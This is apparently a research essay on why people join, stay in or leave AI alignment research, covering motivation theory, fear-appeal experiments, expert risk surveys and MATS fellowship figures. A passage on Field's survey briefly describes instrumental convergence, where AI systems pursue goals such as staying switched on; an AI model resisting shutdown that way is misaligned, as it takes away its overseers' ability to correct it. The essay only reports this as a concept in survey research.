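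Brehm's theory still gives a different prediction from the impartial calculation of the value of joining. On the logistic curve, a fall in the odds of success from 50% to 10% steadily weakens the case for alignment research. In Brehm's theory, the same fall may make a committed researcher work harder until they quit. The odds at which they quit depend on M, so people who care more about the outcome should tolerate worse odds. M may be very high for someone who believes humanity's survival is at stake, which could explain how a deeply pessimistic person can still work long hours.

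Technical difficulty and distrust of institutions should also have different effects. If alignment turns out to be harder than expected, D rises, and at first this should increase effort. If a researcher decides that companies would ignore a solution, D stays the same but M falls, because success has become less useful. This can only bring the point of quitting closer. The theory therefore predicts that losing faith in companies and governments will be more demoralising, at least at first, than a technical setback.

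Brehm's theory also predicts that when people don't know how hard a task is, they put in effort according to how much success matters to them. Many alignment researchers may be in this position, since experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks "nobody knows whether this is possible" might then work very hard, while someone who is confident that it is impossible would stop, even if both would give the same low odds of success.

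Individual thresholds for quitting would be difficult to see in a survey. Suppose 100 researchers all give alignment the same chance of success, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. About 50 of them leave when the shared estimate drops from 20% to 10%, and another 25 leave when it drops to 5%. A graph of how many remain would show a gradual decline, even though each person quit abruptly. To detect the thresholds, a study would have to follow the same people over several years and record both their expectations and their work.

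### Letting go of a goal

Giving up can also take longer than Brehm's formula implies. Eric Klinger proposed in 1975 that people who are losing a goal first try harder, then become frustrated, then depressed, and finally recover as the goal comes to matter less to them. The early burst of effort agrees with Brehm's theory. The later stages suggest that people may still care about a goal well after they have stopped making progress toward it.

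*Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (Carsten Wrosch, Michael Scheier and colleagues, 2003) divides letting go of a goal into withdrawing effort and withdrawing commitment. The researchers asked several groups, including parents of children with cancer, how easily they could abandon goals they could not reach and take up new ones. People who found this easier tended to report greater well-being. The studies relied on questionnaires, so happier people may simply find it easier to let go.

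Applied to alignment, this suggests that researchers are worst off when they no longer believe in the work but still care about its purpose. They may stay in the job for years in that state. Someone who gives up hope of a technical solution can still try to prevent an AI catastrophe in another way. This should be much easier psychologically than giving up on prevention altogether, because the person can keep the same commitment and change only the method.

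### What happened when researchers tried it on climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison than most health threats. It affects everyone, no individual can prevent it, and campaigners have argued for years about whether to sound hopeful or alarmed.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task in which people searched pages of numbers to fund tree planting. The effects were small and differed by outcome. An intervention designed to provoke negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. Belief rose most, by 2.3%, when people read about climate change as something close to them.

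None of the 11 interventions made people do more of the tree-planting task, and several made them do less, including the one that provoked negative emotions. Tiredness may partly explain this, since some interventions required a lot of reading or writing beforehand. Still, alarm increased the easier response but not the laborious one, and a research career takes far more effort than the tree-planting task.

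In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) gave some people an optimistic account of progress in cutting carbon emissions and others a pessimistic one. Those who read the optimistic account saw climate change as less of a risk, felt less distress about it, and were less motivated to do anything about it. They did not feel more effective either.

This result fits Witte's model because the optimistic message reported that things were going better, which lowers the threat, and gave readers little reason to think their own actions would help. "Alignment is going well" might similarly reassure people enough that they leave the field, as happened with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. "Alignment is going badly, but this research could fix it" keeps the threat and offers a remedy. An experiment that only compared optimistic and pessimistic messages would not distinguish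 between these two kinds of hope.

Early experiments on messages about AI risk mostly concern public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe, without reducing their concern about immediate problems such as bias. The experiments did not test whether readers would act on their concern, or whether learning that alignment might fail would change their minds about helping.

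### From a vaccination to a career

Most of this research measures short-term responses. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear appeals affected attitudes and how people processed information more than they affected intentions. Only one of the articles recorded what people did. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine. If people who intend to get a free vaccine often don't get it, intentions are a poor guide to who will spend ten years on interpretability.

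Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked about twice as well for actions that people take once as for those they must repeat (d = 0.43 against 0.21). The experimenters did not randomly assign people to one-time or repeated actions, so some other difference between the studies could explain the gap. Still, the gap suggests that an alarming message might be better at getting people to apply for a fellowship than at keeping them in research afterwards. People can apply in an afternoon, but to stay they must make much the same decision every year, often after the original fear has faded.

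Health messages usually recommend something that protects the person who does it, such as quitting smoking. But an alignment researcher hardly changes their own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and would benefit just as much if somebody else did the work. Bigsby and Albarracín's figures give some reason to think this difference matters. Fear appeals about the environment, where the individual's contribution is also tiny, had the smallest average effect of any topic (d = 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer). But only 11 comparisons concerned the environment, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for environmental and social topics, which was not reliably different from the effect for other topics.

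The participants in these experiments also differ from people considering alignment research. About half of the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's review consisted of 18- to 22-year-olds, an age when people choose careers, but the experimenters had not selected them for any interest in the subject. People considering alignment research have often read about the danger for months and have unusual technical skills. Many will have settled views on whether the work can succeed, and one more message may not change them. An average across the public could also hide the effect on the few people whose decisions matter. If a warning puts off 99 people who would never have become researchers and recruits one who does, the field gains a researcher, but an experiment would record a failure.

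The greatest difficulty in applying these experiments to careers may be their definition of success. A fear appeal recommends one action, and people who do something else count as unpersuaded. That is reasonable when the advice is to get vaccinated, but people can respond to AI risk in several plausible ways. Someone who hears that alignment is nearly impossible and leaves interpretability research to campaign for a pause has rejected only one remedy, yet a study of technical recruitment would record them as lost. In Witte's terms, they are still trying to control the danger, unlike a colleague who leaves because they can no longer bear to think about it.

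## How pessimistic are alignment researchers, and what do surveys say about their motives?

People who work on AI risk tend to think a catastrophe is fairly likely, though their estimates vary widely. In a 2024 survey, most alignment researchers did not think the field was on track to solve alignment. AI researchers in general are much less worried. The surveyors asked very little about why people do alignment research, and none reports asking whether respondents planned to stay in it.

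### Surveys of people who work on AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university institutes to pass the survey on.

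The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI answered the second question with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, a mean of 80%, while people who named another employer averaged 28%. The mean for everyone except these five is still about 35%, so they do not account for the high overall figure on their own. Five volunteers are too few to show what MIRI's staff as a whole believed.

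Another survey of the field at about the same time produced much lower estimates, with its 75 respondents giving a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. That question included deliberate misuse, so the estimates should have been higher than in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger pointed out that the other questionnaire offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. His own survey had a larger share of MIRI staff, and respondents who knew his views may have leaned towards them. Social pressure can also lower estimates. One person who commented on the results remembered feeling uneasy about answering 65% in an earlier survey, when respected colleagues would probably say 10%.

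Neither of Bensinger's questions quite measures alignment pessimism, because answers can also reflect doubts about whether developers would use a solution, and use it well. One respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, explained the gap partly by the scientific doubt that alignment might be impossible. The other two reasons were that a developer might apply a solution badly and that companies might be at a competitive disadvantage if they used it.

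AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* provides a more direct measure, based on the answers of about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, recruited nearly all of them through posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. It gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The researchers rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. They generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that existing research agendas covered the plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

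The same people were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they predicted their colleagues would be. They could still think the field is off track, since a field can make significant progress and not finish in time. They also overestimated how many of their colleagues expected AGI within five years; most did not.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people prominent in work on existential risk, ran the most recent of these surveys. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so some of the estimated risk may come from other causes. Half the respondents thought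 AGI was at least 50% likely by 2033. AGI here meant AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones.

People with shorter timelines tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25), with timelines explaining only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The organisers also asked whether the field should spend more or less on various dangers, on a scale from −2 to +2. Preventing people from using AI to seize power scored +0.78, compared with −0.14 for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. When respondents chose up to three kinds of work that deserved significantly more resources, advocacy and policy were among the top choices, while technical safety research came tenth of fourteen, picked by only 15%.

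Respondents could have given that ranking because they despaired of the technical problem, but also because they thought alignment was going well or already had enough money. Those who expected AGI after 2032 wanted to spend less on misaligned AI, while those with shorter timelines leaned towards spending more, which fits the idea that urgency makes people want to work harder on the problem. However, their answers were about how the field should use its resources, which may differ from what they would do with their own careers.

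One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, given them essays defending it and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. The objection about who was invited is harder to dismiss, and it applies to some extent to every survey of people who chose to work on AI risk. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes a similar point when it compares surveys of long-term AI researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind to polls of specialists in a single branch of philosophy.

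### Surveys of the wider profession

The 5% often quoted as the typical AI researcher's p(doom) comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the profession since 2016. Its survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, after it expanded from two publication venues to six. In 2023 it asked a subset of 1,321 respondents its most direct question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform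 people at every task.

Some researchers object to that assumption. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he read the questions and declined because many were written from the "AI-doomer" point of view. If others with his opinions also declined, the survey overstates the profession's concern. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon".

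For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and did not ask for probabilities. The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 written answers to the question, 10.6% were about malicious use, the largest category, and 3.4%, from about 126 people, were about existential risk.

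The team counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%. Together, the two categories cover at most 7.4% of respondents. In a later account, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because of this second group. Nearly nine in ten respondents thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

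For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field surveyed experts about the reasons for the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field took part. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

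| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gap on the first statement is about two points on a scale that spans only four. But safety researchers made up just 9.3% of the sample, and their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The other groups were concerned too. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were overstated.

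These surveys of the wider profession are already old by AI standards, and opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories are not a random sample, and they may want such tools without thinking that alignment will fail.

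Prominent researchers have also become blunter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

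### Why 3%, 5% and 25% can all be right

| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Chance that misaligned AI makes the future drastically worse | Median 30% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
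| AE Studio | 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Whether research is on track to solve alignment before AGI | Mostly thought not |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 3,718 AI researchers | Their single greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Summit organisers | February 2026 | 59 leaders in existential risk | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25% |

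The 3.4% is a share of people, while the 5% is a probability. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction might still worry most about misuse, which is already happening. That researcher would count towards the AI Impacts survey's median but not the London survey's 3.4%. The London figure shows that existential risk is seldom AI researchers' main worry, but not that 97% of them dismiss it.

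The gap between 5% and 25% has more to do with who answered. People who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of preventing it. This selection can be strong. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had come to hear about existential risk, so its answers reflect who attends such events and are very weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

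Which outcome a question asks about also matters. Bensinger's question covers more than extinction, because a future can be "drastically worse" than it might have been without anybody dying. Several leaders at the 2026 summit said that permanent disempowerment need not be a catastrophe if human values survived it. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was much more likely.

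Only AE Studio asked directly whether the field was likely to solve alignment in time, and its agreement scale cannot distinguish a respondent who gives the field a 40% chance from one who gives it 1%. On the logistic curve, those two people would have very different reasons to stay.

### What respondents revealed about their motives

AE Studio is also the only one of these groups to report much about the respondents themselves. It gave them standard personality questionnaires, and alignment researchers scored higher than the general population for neuroticism (the tendency to feel negative emotions strongly), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. AE Studio suggested that sensitivity to bad outcomes might help attract people to the field.

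That is plausible, but the questionnaires cannot show it. Anxious people may be more likely to take warnings about AI seriously, or working on a possible catastrophe may make people anxious. Most respondents were also under 30, and young adults tend to score higher for neuroticism than older people. But men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and men usually score lower, so a high average score is more striking than it would be in a balanced sample.

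The 18% of respondents who said they helped to lead an alignment organisation included a cluster of people who were very optimistic by temperament. The questions asked about general outlook, such as whether a person sees the glass as half full, and did not mention alignment, so an optimistic leader could still expect the field to fail. Optimists may last longer in difficult work and so reach senior positions, or they may be more willing to start organisations. The finding fits both explanations equally well, and it is based on only about 22 people.

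Respondents could also describe the typical alignment researcher. AE Studio used a language model to summarise the answers. According to the summary, respondents said their colleagues were altruistic, ambitious and intrinsically motivated, meaning they enjoy the work for its own sake, though people may describe their own profession generously.

Respondents to AE Studio's survey also rated interpretability and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do) as the most promising research directions. AE Studio suspected that researchers liked them because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. If so, people may choose work where they can see their own progress, even if they doubt that the field as a whole will succeed. This explanation is a guess, and AE Studio has an interest in the matter because it promotes less popular approaches.

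The other surveys collected almost no information about motives. Bensinger asked for two probabilities, a professional category and an employer. Field asked when people thought humanity should build AGI, and most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", which is a view about policy. The London team asked about worries, and the summit's organisers asked where money and effort should go. None of them reports asking respondents why they had entered their field, how their morale was, whether they had considered leaving or whether they were burned out.

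### The people a survey misses

Suppose 100 pessimists and 100 optimists join alignment research, and over the next few years 40 of the pessimists and 10 of the optimists leave. A survey of the 150 who remain would find that 60 of them, or 40%, are pessimists, but it wouldn't show that pessimists quit four times as often as optimists. A reader might even conclude that pessimism doesn't harm people's careers, because so many pessimists are still working in the field.

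Quite different histories could produce the same survey:

| Pessimists who joined | Pessimists who left | Optimists who joined | Optimists who left | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 60 pessimists, 90 optimists |
| 80 | 20 (25%) | 120 | 30 (25%) | 60 pessimists, 90 optimists |
| 75 | 15 (20%) | 180 | 90 (50%) | 60 pessimists, 90 optimists |

In the second history, pessimism makes no difference to who leaves. In the third, optimists quit more than twice as often, perhaps because they decide, like Adrià Garriga-Alonso, that the problem no longer needs them. If nobody changes their mind, the general relation is:

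odds of pessimism among those who remain = odds among those who joined × (share of pessimists who stay ÷ share of optimists who stay)

In the first history, 100 pessimists and 100 optimists join, so the odds among those who joined are 1. Multiplying by the ratio of their retention rates, 0.6/0.9, gives two-thirds, which matches the 60 pessimists and 90 optimists who remain. A survey of current researchers measures only the left-hand side, the odds among those who remain. To work out who leaves, we would also need to know the mix of views among newcomers. Counts of how many former trainees still work in the field would help only if someone had recorded their views when they started.

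AE Studio's survey is especially likely to miss people who have left. Alignment researchers qualified for the charity payment only if they had grant funding at the time, and the recruitment posts appeared on forums that a disillusioned researcher may have stopped reading. About 60% of respondents had been involved for less than two years. In a field with so many newcomers, a survey largely measures the views people arrive with or form early, and shows little about how those views change over a decade.

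People who never joined because they were pessimistic are also missing. The academics and engineers in Field's sample may include some of them, but he did not ask whether anyone had considered safety research and decided against it.

### Does the work itself make people pessimistic?

Even a perfect correlation between pessimism and alignment careers would not show whether pessimism led people into the field or developed after they joined. Someone may join because the problems are interesting, then come to expect the worst after years of reading about ways AI could go wrong.

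Several findings are compatible with this. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that researchers who had thought more about the social effects of very advanced AI were more likely to believe in existential risk. In Field's data, people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (r = −0.23). This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field suspects that many sceptics do not know the arguments, but the correlation may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk. It is also too small to explain most of the disagreement.

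Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including a warning by Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings had any effect. A few minutes of reading therefore seems unlikely to turn an optimist into a pessimist. The experiment provides much less evidence about the effect of spending several years among colleagues who take the danger for granted.

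*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes how people in the San Francisco Bay Area can work, live, eat lunch and spend their weekends with others from the field, until most of their professional and social lives are within the field. If newcomers adjust their views to fit in, they may be trying to match more pessimism than their colleagues actually feel, since AE Studio's respondents underestimated how hopeful their peers were.

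Views can also change in both directions within a single career. In 2014, before he became MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares reportedly gave humanity only a 5% chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% after a conference where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, then fell again as the political situation worsened. He was still at MIRI in 2022. His answers to a survey about pessimism would have varied by year, with no matching change in his career.

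Changes of mind can completely hide departures. In the first history, 60 pessimists and 90 optimists remained. If 15 of those optimists became pessimists on the job, the field would have 75 of each. Surveys at the beginning and end would both show 50% pessimists, even though 40% of the original pessimists had quit and one in six of the remaining optimists had lost confidence.

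## Has the field kept growing while its members doubted success?

The number of people in technical alignment research roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and applications to the largest training programme nearly doubled between 2024 and 2026. During this period, most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey did not think the field was on track to solve alignment in time. Growth continued despite this pessimism, but pessimism may still have slowed it. These figures don't measure how many more people would have joined or stayed if the outlook had been better.

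### Counting the researchers

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so every estimate depends on who is included. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that about 300 people did technical work, the same figure Aschenbrenner gave a year later. McAleese listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many researchers each had from staff pages, LinkedIn, publications and enquiries to people who worked there, counting two half-time researchers as one. McAleese then checked recent contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, and added about 80 academics, trainees and independent researchers missing from the list.

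Other estimates for 2022 ranged from 100 to 200, and one for 2020 was about 50. Some of the sixfold difference between the 2020 estimate and McAleese's came from more thorough counting, so the field grew less than sixfold in those two years.

McAleese counted again in September 2025 and found about 600 technical researchers at nearly 70 organisations. (The number in governance and other non-technical work rose from about 100 to about 500.) The technical count had doubled in three years, which means growth of about 26% a year, but this is a rough figure. The new list included some organisations that the old one had overlooked, so part of the increase is people who were already in the field. The new list also missed Chinese research groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. It counted 10 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who worked there put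 the number at about 18.

The rest of AI was also growing, perhaps faster. The number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, and OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Paper counts don't directly measure the number of researchers, but alignment researchers may well have become a smaller share of the AI workforce even as their own numbers doubled.

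A headcount also doesn't show turnover. Suppose the field grew steadily from 300 people to 600 over three years. About 415 people must have joined if 10% of researchers left each year, and about 650 if 30% left each year.

### Many more applicants than places

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months. It started in the winter of 2021–22 and is now the largest programme of its kind. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the number of completed applications for five rounds:

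| Cohort | Completed applications | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

Applications to MATS for summer 2026 closed in January, well before the public alarm about AI that September. The number of applications probably grew more than interest did, because MATS had only recently begun to advertise, including at NeurIPS, and some of the increase may be rejected applicants applying again. About a fifth of the 2026 applicants chose the policy track, some alongside a technical one.

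Places have grown more slowly than applications. MATS took 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 and now takes about 120 at a time. It added a third yearly cohort in autumn 2026. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, once put its acceptance rate at about 15%. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd recalled an acceptance rate of about 2% for Anthropic's fellowship, which had begun as a pilot with 10 to 15 places. Kidd also thought applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, were growing by about 370% a year, and credited its marketing.

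With this many applicants, the size of the field is weak evidence of how many people pessimism deters. Suppose that without pessimism twice as many people would have applied to MATS for summer 2026. MATS would still have made about 126 offers, and the number of new researchers would have been the same.

The loss could still matter if pessimism put off the strongest candidates, who usually have the best alternatives. Mentors ranked only 189 of the 2,203 applicants as people they might take. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that employers have money and vacancies but struggle to find people who are good enough. Fast-growing organisations need recruits who can soon lead projects and manage others. The field could therefore suffer badly from losing fifty excellent applicants, even while turning away thousands of others.

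### Where the fellows went

MATS had trained 446 fellows by early 2026. Its best-known statistic is that 80% of them stayed in the field, but it has described this figure in different ways. In an appeal for donations, Kidd said that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. MATS later gave about the same figure for alumni in general. In the interview, Kidd applied it to all 446 fellows and said that the 80% had permanent jobs, but then included independent researchers who live on grants. The figure for pre-2025 alumni is the most informative, because about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months, and counting them as retained while MATS still supports them would show little about whether they stay.

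None of these statements explains how MATS traced people, but an earlier report gives some idea. In 2024, MATS surveyed fellows from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment or control: 49% in jobs or internships, and 29% as independent alignment researchers. MATS said it was also looking up what each of its alumni had gone on to do, mostly from public information, because the survey was incomplete.

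About 56 of roughly 157 alumni said they worked on alignment, but many alumni didn't reply. The true share would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were still in the field, and 90% if all of them were. The later figure of 80% makes the lower end of this range unlikely, provided that MATS traced nearly everyone.

| Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellows up to summer 2023, asked in 2024 | Working, interning or doing independent research on alignment or control | 78% of 72 replies |
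| MATS extension fellows, spring 2024, about five months later | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |
| MATS alumni from before 2025 | Work on AI safety | 80% |
| LASR Labs alumni | Went on to work in AI safety or security | 90% |

The 61% comes from MATS's follow-up of 18 people in a cohort of 36, and another 22% of the 18 were doing some safety-related work. LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London, looks for people who want a technical safety job within a year, so one would expect a high figure. "Went on to work" could also include people who have since left. MATS (2026) reports another survey, of 123 alumni, but warns that it attracted the most engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound.

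"AI safety" covers much more than technical alignment research. It includes policy work, and MATS now also trains people for biosecurity and for founding organisations. A fellow who left alignment research for pause advocacy could still be counted in the 80%. Among the alumni MATS traced, then, at most 80% stayed in technical research, and the real figure could be much lower.

Few people seem to have moved to building more capable AI. Only one of the 72 people in the 2024 survey was working on AI capabilities. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, about 30 worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, though this was a quick estimate from public profiles.

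Despite these doubts, the retention figure helps interpret the headcount. If 30% of alumni left AI safety every year, only 49% would remain after two years, and MATS's figure suggests that they leave more slowly than that. But fellows are a select group, with a mentor's reference and usually a finished piece of research. Applicants MATS rejected have neither, and nobody has published figures on how many of them persist.

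Some people also drop out because they cannot find a job. One former fellow told MATS in 2024 that they had been applying for safety positions for years and that living on short-term grants had become too stressful. They had also begun to doubt that their own work would make a difference, which is different from doubting that anyone can solve alignment. Retention figures combine people who gave up on the problem with people the field never hired.

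### What else was growing

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 greatly increased interest in AI, and some of the people it attracted would have become interested in safety whatever experts thought of the chances of success. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes part of the field's growth to this interest, but argues that the field would have grown far less without field-building. It cites a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, of several hundred people in the field. More than 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path.

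That is good evidence that such projects influence people, though some of those people might have entered the field by another route. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the conclusion, since it is a field-building organisation and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

Funding has grown too. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes it as "surging", so much that grantmakers may take years to spend the money. Kidd said a junior engineer joining a frontier company's safety team could expect around $350,000 a year, and guessed that more senior people earn over a million. Non-profits usually pay less, although METR offers more than $300,000 for most roles.

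MATS's stipend increased only from $4,800 a month in summer 2023 to $5,000 in autumn 2026, so it cannot explain why applications rose, though the careers that the fellowship leads to might. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that money was not the main attraction for everyone.

There are also many more employers. About 40% of the technical researchers in McAleese's 2025 count worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including about 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Kidd, existing teams were growing too, with Anthropic's alignment science team tripling every year and FAR.AI doubling. Most of these jobs did not exist in 2021, so pessimists could not have taken them then. If pessimism does discourage people, new jobs and higher pay could easily have hidden the effect.

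The theory that urgency attracts people has the same problem. It would explain the field's growth, but so would more money, more jobs and far more publicity. It also isn't clear that researchers became more pessimistic over these years, because the surveys asked different people different questions, so the growth can't be attributed to rising pessimism.

### Isolating the effect of pessimism

A useful study would compare pessimists and optimists about alignment who had similar skills, mentors and job offers. For example, before telling applicants whether they have a place, MATS could ask them all how likely they think it is that researchers will solve alignment in time. It would ask separately about timelines and about trust in companies and governments, and keep the answers from the people choosing fellows. It would then follow all the applicants for several years, including those it rejected,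 and record whether they were still doing technical research.

One cohort would be too small for such a study. Suppose that half of 126 fellows are pessimists, and that 70% of the pessimists and 80% of the optimists are still in technical research after three years. That gap of ten percentage points would matter a great deal to the field, but with so few people it could easily arise by chance. With 446 fellows, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in seventy times. MATS has therefore trained enough people for the study, but it would have needed to ask them at the start whether they were pessimistic.

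Even a large study of this kind would leave some doubt, because pessimists may differ from optimists in ways that nobody recorded. An experiment would be more convincing. A programme could randomly send interested people one of two accurate invitations, one stressing how far researchers are from a solution and the other stressing recent progress. Comparing the number of completed applications from each group would show how the message affects entry, but not how long people stay.

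Nobody appears to have done either. MATS is probably in the best position to try, since it already studies its applicants closely. MATS (2026) compiled 31 analyses of its selection process, on topics such as coding tests, references and how repeat applicants fare. Its main findings do not cover how likely applicants thought alignment research was to succeed.

The selection process may even filter out some pessimists. MATS scores applicants on their theory of change, which is their account of how their work would reduce the danger, and the analysis recommends keeping this score because it screens applicants effectively with little effort. Someone who believes that no research will help would find it hard to write a good answer. If so, MATS fellows are more hopeful about their own work than applicants overall, and their high retention is weaker evidence of how pessimists in general would fare.

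## Does talk of catastrophe draw people into the field or put them off?

Warnings of an AI catastrophe probably draw some people into alignment research and put others off, but there is little direct evidence of either. When careers advisers and course organisers describe the danger, they usually add that newcomers can help. Critics such as Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has taught machine learning to millions of people online, think that talk of extinction scares young people away from AI altogether. A resignation at Anthropic brought that talk to an enormous audience in September 2026. Comparing applications before and after the resignation could show which effect is stronger, but the figures are not readily available.

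### How advisers and courses describe the problem

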